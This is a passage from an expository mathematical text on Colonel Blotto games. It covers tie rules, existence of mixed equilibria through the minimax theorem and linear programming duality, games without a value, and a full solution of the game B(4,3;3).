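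The two scores add up to 6 minus the number of ties, so the game is not constant-sum. Two players who both choose (20,20,20,20,20,20) each score 0, whereas the standard rule would give them 3 each. Arad and Rubinstein point out that a player who abandons one battlefield and sends 24 units to each of the others scores 5 against the even split. If enough opponents expect this, it may be better to concentrate on four battlefields, and it isn't obvious where this reasoning should stop.

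Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski treat both rules as cases of one game with equal budgets, in which each player gets α/2 for a tie. Setting α = 1 gives the standard rule and α = 0 gives the Arad–Rubinstein rule. Their equilibrium for the experiment's game is the mixture of 41 allocations described earlier, which gives every battlefield each number from 0 to 40 with probability 1/41.

No reply to this mixture does better than the mixture itself. Against it, s units win a battlefield with probability s/41 if s is at most 41, because s of the 41 equally likely numbers are smaller. Beyond 41 units, the probability stays at 1. A player's units add up to 120, so the expected number of battlefields won is at most 120/41, or about 2.93, and the mixture attains this bound. The bound is below 3 because each battlefield is tied with probability 1/41. For budgets of mK units, where m is a whole number, the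 payoff in this kind of equilibrium is K(m + α/2)/(2m + 1), which becomes K/2 when α = 1.

The players could avoid losing points to ties. Suppose that on every battlefield one player assigns each odd number from 1 to 39 with equal probability, and the other does the same with the even numbers from 0 to 40. They never tie, and each expects to win 3 battlefields. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski show that this pair of strategies is an equilibrium for every α from 0 to 1. The Arad–Rubinstein game thus has one equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is 120/41 and another in which it is 3. This could not happen in a constant-sum game, where a gain for one player is a loss for the other.

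The tie rule also affects which allocations are dominated. Under the standard rule, (115,1,1,1,1,1) weakly dominates (120,0,0,0,0,0), as explained earlier. With α = 0 it does not, because (115,1,1,1,1,1) scores nothing against itself, while (120,0,0,0,0,0) wins the first battlefield against it. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski extend this argument to every α below 2/K. For such α, an allocation scores Kα/2 < 1 against itself, while any different allocation wins at least one battlefield against it, so no allocation weakly dominates another.

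At the other extreme, a high α favors matching the opponent. If α is at least 2(K − 1)/K, which is 5/3 for six battlefields, then both players choosing the same allocation is an equilibrium, whatever that allocation is. Copying the opponent gives a payoff of at least K − 1, and any other reply loses at least one battlefield, so its payoff cannot be higher.

### When the players value battlefields differently

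The game can stay zero-sum when battlefields have unequal values. If battlefield i is worth v_i to both players, A's payoff is the sum of v_i sign(x_i − y_i), B's is its negative, and the marginals still determine the expected payoff. Doubling all of B's payoffs makes no strategic difference, because B's best responses stay the same. If the players disagree about the battlefields' relative values, the game is no longer zero-sum, even after rescaling.

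Suppose there are two battlefields and each player has 2 units. The first battlefield is worth 3/4 to A and 1/4 to B, the second is worth 1/4 to A and 3/4 to B, and a tie gives each player half of their own value. If A wins the first and B the second, both earn 3/4. If it goes the other way, both earn 1/4. Both players therefore do better when each wins the battlefield they value more, and they can achieve this in pure strategies. When A plays (2,0) and B plays (0,2), neither gains by changing alone. A cannot win the second battlefield and can tie it only by moving both units there, which also ties the first and cuts A's payoff from 3/4 to 1/2. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum colonel Blotto games*, characterise the valuations for which such equilibria exist.

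Equilibria of these games can also have different payoffs. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, show this for a divisible resource, and for more than a few exceptional combinations of values. In their analysis, a limited budget puts an implicit price on each player's resource, and the ratio of the two prices determines on which battlefields each player bids as the stronger side. Several ratios can be consistent with the same budgets. Switching from one to another makes some battlefields more competitive and others less so, which lowers one player's payoff and raises the other's.

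*The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) studies games with more than two players who may value the same battlefield differently. Each player's payoff is still a sum over battlefields, and players who tie for the largest force on a battlefield share its prize equally. Algorithms that rely on two players and a constant sum do not apply directly, and even approximate equilibria become hard to compute.

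## Why a mixed equilibrium always exists

B(3,2;2) has no pure equilibrium. Each of A's four rows in the payoff matrix contains a 0, so B can hold A to 0 against any fixed allocation. Each of B's three columns contains a 1/2, so A can earn 1/2 against any fixed allocation of B's. In a pure equilibrium both players would be playing best responses, so A's payoff would have to be both 0 and 1/2. This is why the best responses to (2,1) cycled earlier.

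Every Blotto game with whole units, including this one, has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. Dziubiński establishes this in one sentence by noting that the game is finite and zero-sum. The argument relies on the minimax theorem, whose proof uses both properties.

### When fixed allocations are enough

Some Blotto games have an equilibrium without any randomising. In B(2,1;2), the payoffs to A are:

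| | B: (1,0) | B: (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| A: (2,0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| A: (1,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A: (0,2) | 0 | 1/2 |

With (1,1), A ties the battlefield where B sends its unit and wins the other. No entry in the table exceeds 1/2, so A cannot do better, and B gets the same result from either allocation against (1,1). The value is 1/2, and (1,1) forms an equilibrium with each of B's allocations.

Pure equilibria also exist when B has fewer than m units, where m is A/K rounded down. A can then put at least m units on every battlefield and win them all, so the value is 1. As Dziubiński notes, every strategy of B's is a best response, because B loses every battlefield whatever it plays. In B(5,1;2), for example, A can play (3,2).

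With one more unit, B may benefit from keeping its allocation secret. In B(4,2;2), A can guarantee 1/2 by always playing (2,2). If B fixes an allocation, A can win both battlefields, since (3,1) beats (2,0), (1,3) beats (0,2) and (2,2) beats (1,1). B can hold A to 1/2 only by randomising, for instance by playing (2,0) or (0,2) with equal probability. The value is 1/2 and A has an optimal pure strategy, but no equilibrium exists in which both players use pure strategies.

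With equal budgets and two battlefields, every payoff is 0, because a player with more units than the opponent on one battlefield has fewer on the other. Every pair of allocations is therefore an equilibrium. With K ≥ 3 battlefields and X units per player, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when X ≤ K.

Suppose first that X is larger than K. As in the earlier example with 6 units on three battlefields, the opponent can abandon a battlefield where the player has at least 2 units, win two others, and match the player on the rest. Each player can therefore always find a reply with a positive payoff, so no pair of allocations is stable. With three battlefields, this already happens when each player has 4 units.

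Suppose X is at most K, and a player sends single units to X different battlefields. Because the two budgets are equal, the opponent's total surplus equals their total deficit. The opponent has a surplus of at least one unit on each battlefield they win and a deficit of exactly one on each they lose. They therefore never win more battlefields than they lose, so two players who both allocate this way are in equilibrium. The earlier example, (1,1,1) against itself in B(3,3;3), is one such equilibrium.

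### What each player can guarantee

For the remaining games, let the guarantee of A's mixed strategy ξ be its expected payoff against B's best reply. To find it, it is enough to check B's pure allocations. Let u be the max-min value, which is the best guarantee among all of A's mixed strategies.

Similarly, a mixed strategy ζ for B puts a ceiling on A's payoff, which is the most that any of A's allocations earns against ζ. Let v, the min-max value, be the lowest ceiling that B can set. Both u and v exist because each player chooses from a closed and bounded set of probabilities, and the guarantee and the ceiling vary continuously with those probabilities.

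One inequality between the two is easy. Take any ξ and any ζ and let them meet. A's expected payoff is at least the guarantee of ξ and at most the ceiling of ζ:

guarantee of ξ ≤ h(ξ, ζ) ≤ ceiling of ζ.

This holds for every pair, including the best ξ and the best ζ, so u ≤ v.

Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, describe u and v as A's payoffs when the players move in turn. A gets u if A announces a mixed strategy first and B replies knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. A gets v if B announces first. Announcing first is never an advantage, so the remaining question is whether it is ever a disadvantage.

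With fixed allocations in B(3,2;2), A gets 0 by announcing first and 1/2 by replying. Randomising removes this difference. If A plays (2,1) and (1,2) with probability 1/2 each, A's expected payoff is 1/4 against (2,0), 1/2 against (1,1) and 1/4 against (0,2), so A can guarantee at least 1/4. If B plays (2,0) and (0,2) with probability 1/2 each, all four of A's allocations give A exactly 1/4, so B can hold A to 1/4. Since 1/4 ≤ u ≤ v ≤ 1/4, the value of the game is u = v = 1/4.

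Here we could guess the two strategies and check them. By the minimax theorem, u = v in every finite zero-sum game, including those where we can't guess the strategies.

### The two linear programs

A linear program is the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Finding the best guarantee is a problem of this kind. In B(3,2;2), let a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ be the probabilities of A's allocations (3,0), (2,1), (1,2) and (0,3). A wants the largest u that satisfies one inequality for each of B's allocations:

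| B's allocation | Condition on A's probabilities |
|---|---|
| (2,0) | (a₁ + a₂)/2 ≥ u |
| (1,1) | (a₂ + a₃)/2 ≥ u |
| (0,2) | (a₃ + a₄)/2 ≥ u |

The four probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Averaging the conditions for (2,0) and (0,2) gives (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/4 ≥ u, so u is at most 1/4. A reaches this bound whenever a₁ + a₂ and a₃ + a₄ are both 1/2 and a₂ + a₃ is at least 1/2. A therefore has many optimal strategies, including the even mixture of (2,1) and (1,2) and the even mixture of all four allocations.

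B looks for the smallest v. With probabilities b₁, b₂ and b₃ for (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2), the conditions are:

| A's allocation | Condition on B's probabilities |
|---|---|
| (3,0) | b₁/2 ≤ v |
| (2,1) | (b₁ + b₂)/2 ≤ v |
| (1,2) | (b₂ + b₃)/2 ≤ v |
| (0,3) | b₃/2 ≤ v |

Averaging the conditions for (2,1) and (1,2) gives (1 + b₂)/4 ≤ v, so v is at least 1/4. It can equal 1/4 only if b₂ is 0 and the other two probabilities are each 1/2, so B has exactly one optimal strategy.

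The bound on A's guarantee came from putting weight 1/2 on each of the conditions for (2,0) and (0,2), and these weights are B's optimal strategy. The bound on B's ceiling came from weighting the conditions for (2,1) and (1,2) equally, and these weights are an optimal strategy for A.

The same thing happens in any finite zero-sum game. A's program has a condition for every allocation y of B's:

maximise u subject to Σ_x ξ(x) h(x, y) ≥ u for every y,

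where the ξ(x) are non-negative and sum to 1. Multiply each condition by a probability ζ(y) and add them up. The result is u ≤ h(ξ, ζ), and the right-hand side is at most the ceiling of ζ. Every mixed strategy of B's therefore yields an upper bound on A's best guarantee, and the search for the lowest such bound is B's own program:

minimise v subject to Σ_y ζ(y) h(x, y) ≤ v for every x.

Two programs related in this way are called duals of each other. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) sets out the two theorems that connect them. Weak duality means that the maximum of one program cannot exceed the minimum of the other, which is the easy inequality u ≤ v again. Strong duality is the deeper result that if both programs have feasible solutions (ones that satisfy all the conditions), their best values are equal.

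Both linear programs have feasible solutions, because any probabilities for A satisfy the constraints when u = −1, and any probabilities for B satisfy them when v = 1. By strong duality, the optimal values of u and v are equal.

Every entry of a Blotto payoff matrix is a rational number, so the data in these linear programs are rational. A linear program with rational data has a rational optimal solution whenever it has any optimal solution. The value of every game B(A,B;K) is therefore rational, and each player has an optimal strategy in which every probability is rational.

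### Why the gap has to close

Most textbooks derive strong duality, a theorem about linear inequalities, without mentioning games, so the argument isn't circular. But it doesn't make clear why the result holds. Von Stengel's favourite proof of the minimax theorem, which Lynn Loomis published in 1946, doesn't use duality and is about half a page long.

The proof is by induction on the total number of pure strategies in the game. If each player has only one, u and v are equal. Otherwise, assume the theorem holds for all smaller games. Let ξ be a strategy of A's that guarantees u, and ζ a strategy of B's that caps A's payoff at v.

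1. Suppose every allocation of A's earns exactly v against ζ, and every allocation of B's concedes exactly u against ξ. Then h(ξ, ζ) equals both u and v, so they are the same number.
2. If not, some allocation falls short. Say A has an allocation x° that earns strictly less than v against ζ. (If B has one that concedes strictly more than u, the argument is the same with the players exchanged.) Delete x°. The smaller game has a value w, by assumption, and B has a strategy ζ′ that caps A at w there.
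3. Losing an option cannot help A, so w ≤ u and w ≤ v.
4. Suppose w were strictly less than v. B could then play ζ most of the time and ζ′ with a small probability ε. Each of A's remaining allocations would earn at most (1 − ε)v + εw, which is below v. The deleted allocation x° was already below v, and it stays there if ε is small enough. B would have found a ceiling lower than v, which is impossible, since v is the lowest.
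5. So w = v. Together with w ≤ u ≤ v, this gives u = v.

In B(3,2;2), the proof deletes only B's allocation (1,1). Against the even mixture of (2,1) and (1,2), B loses 1/2 with (1,1) and 1/4 with either other allocation. After the deletion, every remaining allocation of either player yields 1/4 against the other's optimal strategy, and step 1 completes the proof.

Let V be the common value of u and v, and let ξ and ζ be optimal strategies for A and B. Since ξ guarantees A at least V and ζ limits A to at most V, A's payoff is exactly V when both are played. If A switches to another strategy, ζ still limits A to at most V, and if B switches, ξ still guarantees A at least V. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so ξ and ζ form a Nash equilibrium.

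### Borel's doubt and von Neumann's theorem

Borel's 1921 note appeared seven years before the minimax theorem. He studied symmetric games, in which both players have the same strategies and prospects, as in Blotto with equal budgets. The value of such a game can only be 0, so the question is whether some mixed strategy does not lose on average against any opposing strategy. Borel found that one always exists when there are three pure strategies, and later when there are five, but suspected that larger games would not always have one.

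The doubt was reasonable. With three strategies, either one of them never loses and the player can use it every time, or they beat one another in a circle like rock, paper and scissors. In the second case, suppose rock beats scissors by r points, scissors beats paper by s and paper beats rock by t. Playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities proportional to s, r and t gives an expected payoff of 0 against every strategy. With any larger odd number of strategies, there are still weights that balance every column of the table in this way, but some may be negative, so they can't always be used as probabilities. The small cases don't show why there should always be a suitable set of non-negative weights.

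In 1928, John von Neumann published the first proof that u = v for every finite zero-sum game, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"). His argument was topological and hard to follow. Jean Ville gave a much simpler one in 1938, in a volume on games of chance based on Borel's lectures. The same volume contains a solution of the Blotto game with a divisible resource, equal budgets and three battlefields.

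Ville's theorem, in von Stengel's form, is that exactly one of two things is true for any table of payoffs: B has a mixed strategy that holds A to 0 or less against every row, or A has a mixed strategy that earns strictly more than 0 against every column. The minimax theorem follows from this. Subtracting u, A's best guarantee, from every entry gives a table in which A cannot guarantee more than 0, because that would mean guaranteeing more than u in the original. So B has a strategy that holds A to 0 or less in the new table, and the same strategy holds A to u in the original. Hence v is at most u, and since the easy inequality gives u at most v, the two are equal.

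The link with linear programming came later. According to von Stengel, George Dantzig explained his first ideas on the subject to von Neumann in October 1947, and von Neumann responded with an "eye-popping" lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and the minimax theorem were equivalent, and textbooks have often repeated this claim. Von Stengel points out that the standard derivation of duality from the minimax theorem is incomplete.

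Dantzig's derivation of linear programming duality from the minimax theorem turns a linear program into a symmetric game with one extra pure strategy. If an optimal strategy uses the extra one with positive probability, dividing by that probability gives a solution of the program. If the extra strategy does strictly worse than the others, the program has no solution. But the extra strategy may have probability 0 without doing worse, and then we learn nothing about the program from the game. The usual assumption for excluding this case is so strong that it proves duality without using games. Von Stengel repairs the derivation, but the existence of a mixed equilibrium in Blotto needs only the opposite direction, from duality to the minimax theorem, which doesn't have this problem.

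### Nash's theorem

John Nash found a different route around 1950, one that does not need the players' interests to be opposed. The version of 1951 starts from an arbitrary pair of mixed strategies and adjusts it. For each allocation x, let the gain be the amount by which x would do better than A's current strategy against ζ, or 0 if it would not do better. A's new probabilities are

ξ′(x) = (ξ(x) + gain(x)) / (1 + total of all gains),

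and B adjusts in the same way. Suppose A plays (2,1) in B(3,2;2) while B plays (0,2), so that A's payoff is 0. A would gain 1/2 by switching to (1,2) or to (0,3), and nothing by switching to (3,0). The total gain is 1, so the adjustment lowers the probability of (2,1) from 1 to 1/2 and gives 1/4 each to (1,2) and (0,3). B has no better reply to (2,1), and stays put.

The adjustment is a continuous map from pairs of mixed strategies to pairs of mixed strategies. The set of these pairs is closed, bounded and convex, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the adjustment leaves some pair unchanged. All the gains must be 0 at that pair. A's current payoff is an average over the allocations A uses, so at least one of them does no better than the average and has a gain of 0. If any of A's other gains were positive, the division would reduce the probability of the allocation with gain 0, and the pair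 would change. The same argument applies to B. A pair of strategies with no gains for either player is a Nash equilibrium.

This argument proves that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, whatever the number of players, so it covers the Arad–Rubinstein game. But it establishes less about the equilibria, which can have different payoffs, as they do in that game. It also doesn't provide a method for finding one. Repeating the adjustment may not lead to a fixed point, and there is no longer a pair of linear programs to solve. In a zero-sum game, A can solve A's program without knowing B's plans, but here how good A's strategy is depends on which strategy B uses. Some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only one equilibrium, and it involves irrational probabilities.

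### Infinitely many choices

A zero-sum game with infinitely many strategies may have no mixed equilibrium. Aspect and Ewerhart mention an example that Abraham Wald published in 1945, in which two players each name a positive whole number and the higher number wins. This is Blotto on a single battlefield without budgets. Whatever probabilities one player chooses, the other can name a number high enough to win with probability as close to 1 as they like. The max-min value is therefore −1 and the min-max value is +1, so no equilibrium exists.

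A game can lack a value even when a budget limits the players' choices. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe described such a game, in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The maximising player chooses x and the minimising player chooses y. The payoff is −1 if y is above x by less than 1/2, 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and +1 otherwise.

Sion and Wolfe's game is a Blotto game in which one player has a head start. Each player divides one unit of a divisible resource between two battlefields. The maximising player sends x to the first battlefield and the minimising player sends y. Each sends the rest to the second, where the minimising player already has half a unit. If y is below x, the maximising player wins the first battlefield and loses the second. If y is above x by less than 1/2, the maximising player loses both. If y is above x by more than 1/2, the maximising player loses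 the first and wins the second. The payoff is the number of battlefields the maximising player wins minus the number that player loses, plus 1.

The maximising player can guarantee at least 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and no strategy guarantees more. The minimising player can hold the payoff to at most 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and no strategy guarantees a lower limit. The gap between 1/3 and 3/7 therefore remains even with mixed strategies. The gap also rules out near-equilibria, because a zero-sum game has a value if and only if, for every ε > 0, some pair of strategies leaves neither player able to gain more than ε by deviating.

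Aspect and Ewerhart explain that the outcome depends on who can bid closest to 1/2 without reaching it. There is no largest number below 1/2, so whoever replies to an announced strategy can always bid closer. A finite grid does have a largest number below 1/2, and the minimax theorem applies again. If the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps, at least four, the value is 2/5, and both players choose the point just below the middle with probability 1/5.

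Aspect and Ewerhart show that the value of the finite game depends on the grid, so 2/5 cannot be treated as the "true" value of the infinite game. With an odd number of steps, at least five, and the same payoff rule, the value is 3/7. The odd grid contains no two points exactly 1/2 apart, and three ways of adjusting the rule to restore those ties give 2/5, 1/3 and 1/2, the last of which lies outside the gap. The infinite game does have a value if the head start is changed slightly from half a unit. The value is 1/3 if the head start is slightly larger and 1/2 if it is slightly smaller.

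Like the game with a head start, the ordinary Blotto game with a divisible resource has infinitely many allocations and payoffs that jump at ties. General existence theorems for infinite games allow only certain jumps. Perchet and colleagues and Boix-Adserà and colleagues both state that existence follows from theorems of this type, but Bichler and Ghosh, writing about the two-player game, note that the conditions of the cited theorems can fail. They prove directly that the max-min and min-max values agree. For many budgets, existence was already known because Gross and Wagner and later authors had given explicit equilibria. With whole units, a mixed equilibrium always exists because the number of allocations is finite, however large.

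### Payoffs that do not average

The proofs also rely on the expected payoff being bilinear in the two players' mixed strategies. Loomis's argument uses this in step 4, where B mixes ζ and ζ′. Expected payoffs in a finite game are always bilinear, even under the war-winning objectives.

*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which the players first allocate units and then play a small zero-sum game on each battlefield, with payoffs that depend on the numbers sent there. With whole units, an equilibrium always exists if the overall payoff is the sum over battlefields. This guarantee fails under a worst-case objective, in which the overall payoff is the lowest expected payoff on any battlefield.

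Their counterexample has two battlefields and two units for each player. If the maximising player sends s units to a battlefield and the minimising player sends t, the payoff there is (s + 1)/(t + 1), and the players make no further choices. The maximising player can guarantee 2/3 by sending one unit to each battlefield. The minimising player's best replies to this are (2,0) and (0,2), each of which gives a payoff of 2/3 on one battlefield and 2 on the other.

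If the minimising player tosses a coin between these two replies, the expected payoff on each battlefield is (2/3 + 2)/2 = 4/3, so the lower of the two is also 4/3. This is twice the 2/3 that the player concedes with either reply alone. Randomising therefore hurts the minimising player here, whereas in ordinary Blotto it helps the weaker side.

The minimising player cannot set a ceiling below 1, because the maximising player can copy the opponent's mixed strategy and draw from it independently. On each battlefield the expected payoff is then the average of s + 1 times the average of 1/(t + 1), where s and t have the same distribution, and this product is at least 1. Playing (1,1) achieves a ceiling of exactly 1. Afiouni and colleagues put the min-max value at 0.8 because their calculation lets the maximising player reply only with a single allocation. Allowing mixed replies raises it to 1,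 which still differs from 2/3, so there is no equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the maximising player's strategy would guarantee the equilibrium payoff and the minimising player's would cap it there, so the two values would be equal.

The order of averaging and taking the lower battlefield result matters. If the payoff were instead found by taking the lower result after each draw and then averaging over the draws, every pair of allocations would have a fixed payoff, and the game would be an ordinary finite game with value 2/3.

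Afiouni and colleagues list where equilibria are certain to exist:

| Who allocates units, and what counts | Whole units | Divisible resource, no randomising over allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, sum of battlefields | always | not always |
| Both players, worst battlefield | not always | not always |
| Maximising player only, sum | always | if payoffs are linear in the allocation |
| Maximising player only, worst battlefield | always | if payoffs are continuous in the allocation |

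With whole units, a mixed equilibrium still exists under the worst-case objective if only the maximising player allocates them, as when a defender guards several sites against an attacker. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest weighted average, so the attacker can be allowed to choose which battlefield counts, with any probabilities. The attacker then picks a battlefield and an action there, which makes the payoff bilinear again, so the minimax theorem applies.

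The right-hand column covers players who must commit to a single allocation, so it doesn't contradict the results on divisible resources. In one of the counterexamples, the maximising player has 2 units and the minimising player has 1, and the maximising player's payoff is their total surplus over the battlefields where they have more. With fixed allocations, the maximising player can guarantee a payoff of only 1, while the minimising player can limit it to no less than 3/2, by splitting their unit evenly. If the maximising player may instead toss a coin between (2,0) and (0,2), their expected payoff is 3/2 however the opponent divides the unit, which matches the minimising player's limit.

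## Payoff-equivalent and interchangeable equilibria

Most Blotto games have many equilibria. In B(3,2;2), for example, A has many optimal strategies, and each forms an equilibrium with B's only optimal strategy. Two players who each work out an equilibrium on their own may therefore find different ones. This does no harm because, as Dziubiński notes, all equilibria of a Blotto game are payoff-equivalent and interchangeable.

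Equilibria are payoff-equivalent if each player gets the same payoff in all of them. Let (ξ₁, ζ₁) and (ξ₂, ζ₂) be two equilibria, with A's strategy listed first and B's second. They are interchangeable if (ξ₁, ζ₂) and (ξ₂, ζ₁) are also equilibria.

### Proof from the saddle-point inequalities

In a zero-sum game, B gains exactly when A's payoff falls. The two conditions for an equilibrium, that A cannot gain by changing alone and that B cannot either, therefore fit on one line about A's payoff h:

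h(ξ, ζ₁) ≤ h(ξ₁, ζ₁) ≤ h(ξ₁, ζ) for every strategy ξ of A's and every strategy ζ of B's.

These are called the saddle-point inequalities because A's payoff is at its highest as A's strategy varies and at its lowest as B's varies, just as the seat of a saddle is the highest point in one direction and the lowest in the other.

Now take two equilibria and apply the inequalities four times:

1. h(ξ₁, ζ₁) ≤ h(ξ₁, ζ₂), because B cannot lower A's payoff by leaving the first equilibrium for ζ₂.
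2. h(ξ₁, ζ₂) ≤ h(ξ₂, ζ₂), because A cannot raise its payoff by leaving the second equilibrium for ξ₁.
3. h(ξ₂, ζ₂) ≤ h(ξ₂, ζ₁), because B cannot lower A's payoff by leaving the second equilibrium for ζ₁.
4. h(ξ₂, ζ₁) ≤ h(ξ₁, ζ₁), because A cannot raise its payoff by leaving the first equilibrium for ξ₂.

The chain ends where it began, so all four numbers are equal. In particular h(ξ₁, ζ₁) = h(ξ₂, ζ₂), and the equilibria are payoff-equivalent.

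The crossed pair (ξ₁, ζ₂) has the same payoff, but we still have to show that it is an equilibrium. If A switches to any ξ, then

h(ξ, ζ₂) ≤ h(ξ₂, ζ₂) = h(ξ₁, ζ₂),

where the inequality holds because (ξ₂, ζ₂) is an equilibrium and the equality comes from the chain. If B switches to any ζ, then

h(ξ₁, ζ) ≥ h(ξ₁, ζ₁) = h(ξ₁, ζ₂),

because (ξ₁, ζ₁) is an equilibrium. Neither player can gain, so (ξ₁, ζ₂) is an equilibrium. Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 proves the same for (ξ₂, ζ₁).

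The proof does not depend on the number of allocations, so it also covers the game with a divisible resource. It does require the players' interests to be exactly opposed. If the players had separate payoff functions, lines 1 and 3 would concern B's payoff and lines 2 and 4 A's, so they would no longer form a chain. John Nash noted in *Equilibrium points in n person games* (1950) that any two equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this can fail in other games.

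### The set of all equilibria

The equilibria are exactly the pairs made of one optimal strategy for A and one for B. The existence proof showed that every such pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, if (ξ₁, ζ₁) is an equilibrium, its payoff is V, so the right-hand saddle-point inequality becomes h(ξ₁, ζ) ≥ V for every ζ. Thus ξ₁ guarantees A the value and is optimal. The left-hand inequality likewise shows that ζ₁ is optimal for B.

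Because equilibria are interchangeable, the search for them splits into two separate problems, one for each player. A's optimal strategies are the solutions of A's linear program. The program has finitely many linear constraints and the probabilities are bounded, so the solutions form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Any weighted average of two optimal strategies is optimal, and every optimal strategy is a weighted average of the corners. The same holds for B.

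In B(3,2;2), A's polytope of optimal strategies is a triangle. Its corners are the even mixtures of (2,1) with (1,2), of (3,0) with (1,2), and of (2,1) with (0,3). The even mixture of all four allocations lies halfway between the last two corners. B's polytope is a single point, so the set of equilibria is also a triangle.

### B(4,3;3) solved in full

With 4 units against 3 on three battlefields, A has 15 allocations and B has 10, so the payoff table has 150 cells. Randomly shuffling an allocation across the battlefields doesn't lower the payoff a player can guarantee, so we can find the value from the Colonel Lotto game, which uses unordered allocations. A has four of these and B has three.

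To fill in a cell, compare each of A's three numbers with each of B's, count +1, 0 or −1 each time, and divide the total by 9. For ⟨2,1,1⟩ against ⟨2,1,0⟩, the 2 ties once and wins twice, for +2. Each 1 loses once, ties once and wins once, for 0. The total is 2, so the payoff is 2/9. In ninths, the table is:

| A's unordered allocation | B: ⟨3,0,0⟩ | B: ⟨2,1,0⟩ | B: ⟨1,1,1⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨4,0,0⟩ | 1 | −1 | −3 |
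| ⟨3,1,0⟩ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ⟨2,2,0⟩ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ⟨2,1,1⟩ | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The 2 in the bottom row is the smallest entry in its row and the largest in its column. A can therefore guarantee 2/9 by shuffling ⟨2,1,1⟩, and B can hold A to 2/9 by shuffling ⟨2,1,0⟩, so the value is 2/9. B(4,3;3) has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because two fixed allocations on three battlefields always give a payoff that is a multiple of 1/3, and 2/9 is not.

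The table also shows that no optimal strategy for A can include ⟨4,0,0⟩ or ⟨3,1,0⟩, because against ⟨2,1,0⟩ both earn A less than 2/9 and no allocation earns more than 2/9. If A plays ⟨2,1,1⟩ with probability p and ⟨2,2,0⟩ otherwise, its payoff against ⟨3,0,0⟩ is [3p + (1 − p)]/9 = (1 + 2p)/9, which is at least 2/9 only if p is at least 1/2. An optimal strategy for B must always play ⟨2,1,0⟩, because any other allocation gives A 3/9 against ⟨2,1,1⟩.

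We still have to find out how the players may distribute probability among the orderings. Let a_i be the probability that A plays the ordering of (2,1,1) with its 2 on battlefield i, and b_j the probability that A plays the ordering of (2,2,0) that leaves battlefield j empty. Suppose B sends nothing to battlefield i, 1 unit to battlefield j, and 2 units to the third. Going through A's six allocations, A wins one battlefield more than it loses in four cases. The exceptions are the allocation with probability a_i and the one with probability b_j, where the players win equally many. A's expected wins minus losses are therefore

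1 − a_i − b_j,

which must be at least 3 × 2/9 = 2/3. So a_i + b_j is at most 1/3 whenever i and j are different battlefields. Adding this up for (i, j) = (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1) gives a total of at most 1. But the six probabilities add up to exactly 1, so each of the three sums must equal 1/3. The same goes for the other three pairs. This is possible only if all the a_i are equal and all the b_j are equal.

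A's optimal strategies thus form a line segment. At one end, A plays each ordering of (2,1,1) with probability 1/3. We call this the plain shuffle. At the other end, the half-and-half mixture, A plays each of the six orderings of (2,1,1) and (2,2,0) with probability 1/6.

B may use only the six orderings of (2,1,0), and must hold A's expected wins minus losses to 2/3. If A plays (2,1,1), the expected difference is 1 minus the probability that B leaves the first battlefield empty. B must therefore leave each battlefield empty with probability at least 1/3, and hence exactly 1/3, because every ordering leaves one battlefield empty. If A plays (2,2,0), the expected difference is the probability that B sends 0 or 2 units to the third battlefield. B can therefore send 2 units to any battlefield with probability at most 1/3, and hence exactly 1/3, because every ordering sends 2 units to one battlefield.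 So B sends 0, 1 or 2 units to each battlefield with equal probability.

Two cycles of three allocations do this:

- the 2-1-0 cycle: (2,1,0), (0,2,1) and (1,0,2), with probability 1/3 each
- the 0-1-2 cycle: (0,1,2), (2,0,1) and (1,2,0), with probability 1/3 each.

The only other strategies that work are weighted averages of the two cycles. Any allocation from one cycle agrees with any allocation from the other on exactly one battlefield. For instance, (2,1,0) and (2,0,1) are the only orderings that send 2 units to the first battlefield, so their probabilities must add up to 1/3. The same holds for every such pair, so all the allocations within a cycle have equal probability.

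B's optimal strategies also form a segment. Any optimal strategy for A forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for B, so the equilibria of B(4,3;3) form a square. Its four corners pair A's plain shuffle or half-and-half mixture with B's 2-1-0 or 0-1-2 cycle.

To check the corners, start with what B can achieve. A's payoffs in ninths are:

| A's strategy | B: any ordering of (3,0,0) | B: any ordering of (2,1,0) | B: (1,1,1) |
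|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffle | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Both cycles consist of orderings of (2,1,0), so A gets 2/9 at every corner, and no reply by B lowers that score. Against either cycle, A's expected score on a battlefield is −2/3 with no units, 0 with one, 2/3 with two, and 1 with three or four. Averaged over the three battlefields, the score is 2/9 for orderings of (2,1,1) and (2,2,0), 1/9 for orderings of (3,1,0), and −1/9 for orderings of (4,0,0). A therefore cannot get more than 2/9, so all four corners are equilibria.

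In all of them, as everywhere else in the square, A wins one more battlefield than B with probability 2/3 and the same number with probability 1/3.

A pair of strategies can yield the value of the game without being an equilibrium. Suppose A plays the half-and-half mixture and B shuffles (3,0,0). A gets the value, 2/9, and B has no better reply, but A could get 3/9 by switching to the plain shuffle. B's strategy is a best response to one of A's optimal strategies but is not optimal itself, so the interchange rule does not apply to it.

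### Playing without an agreement

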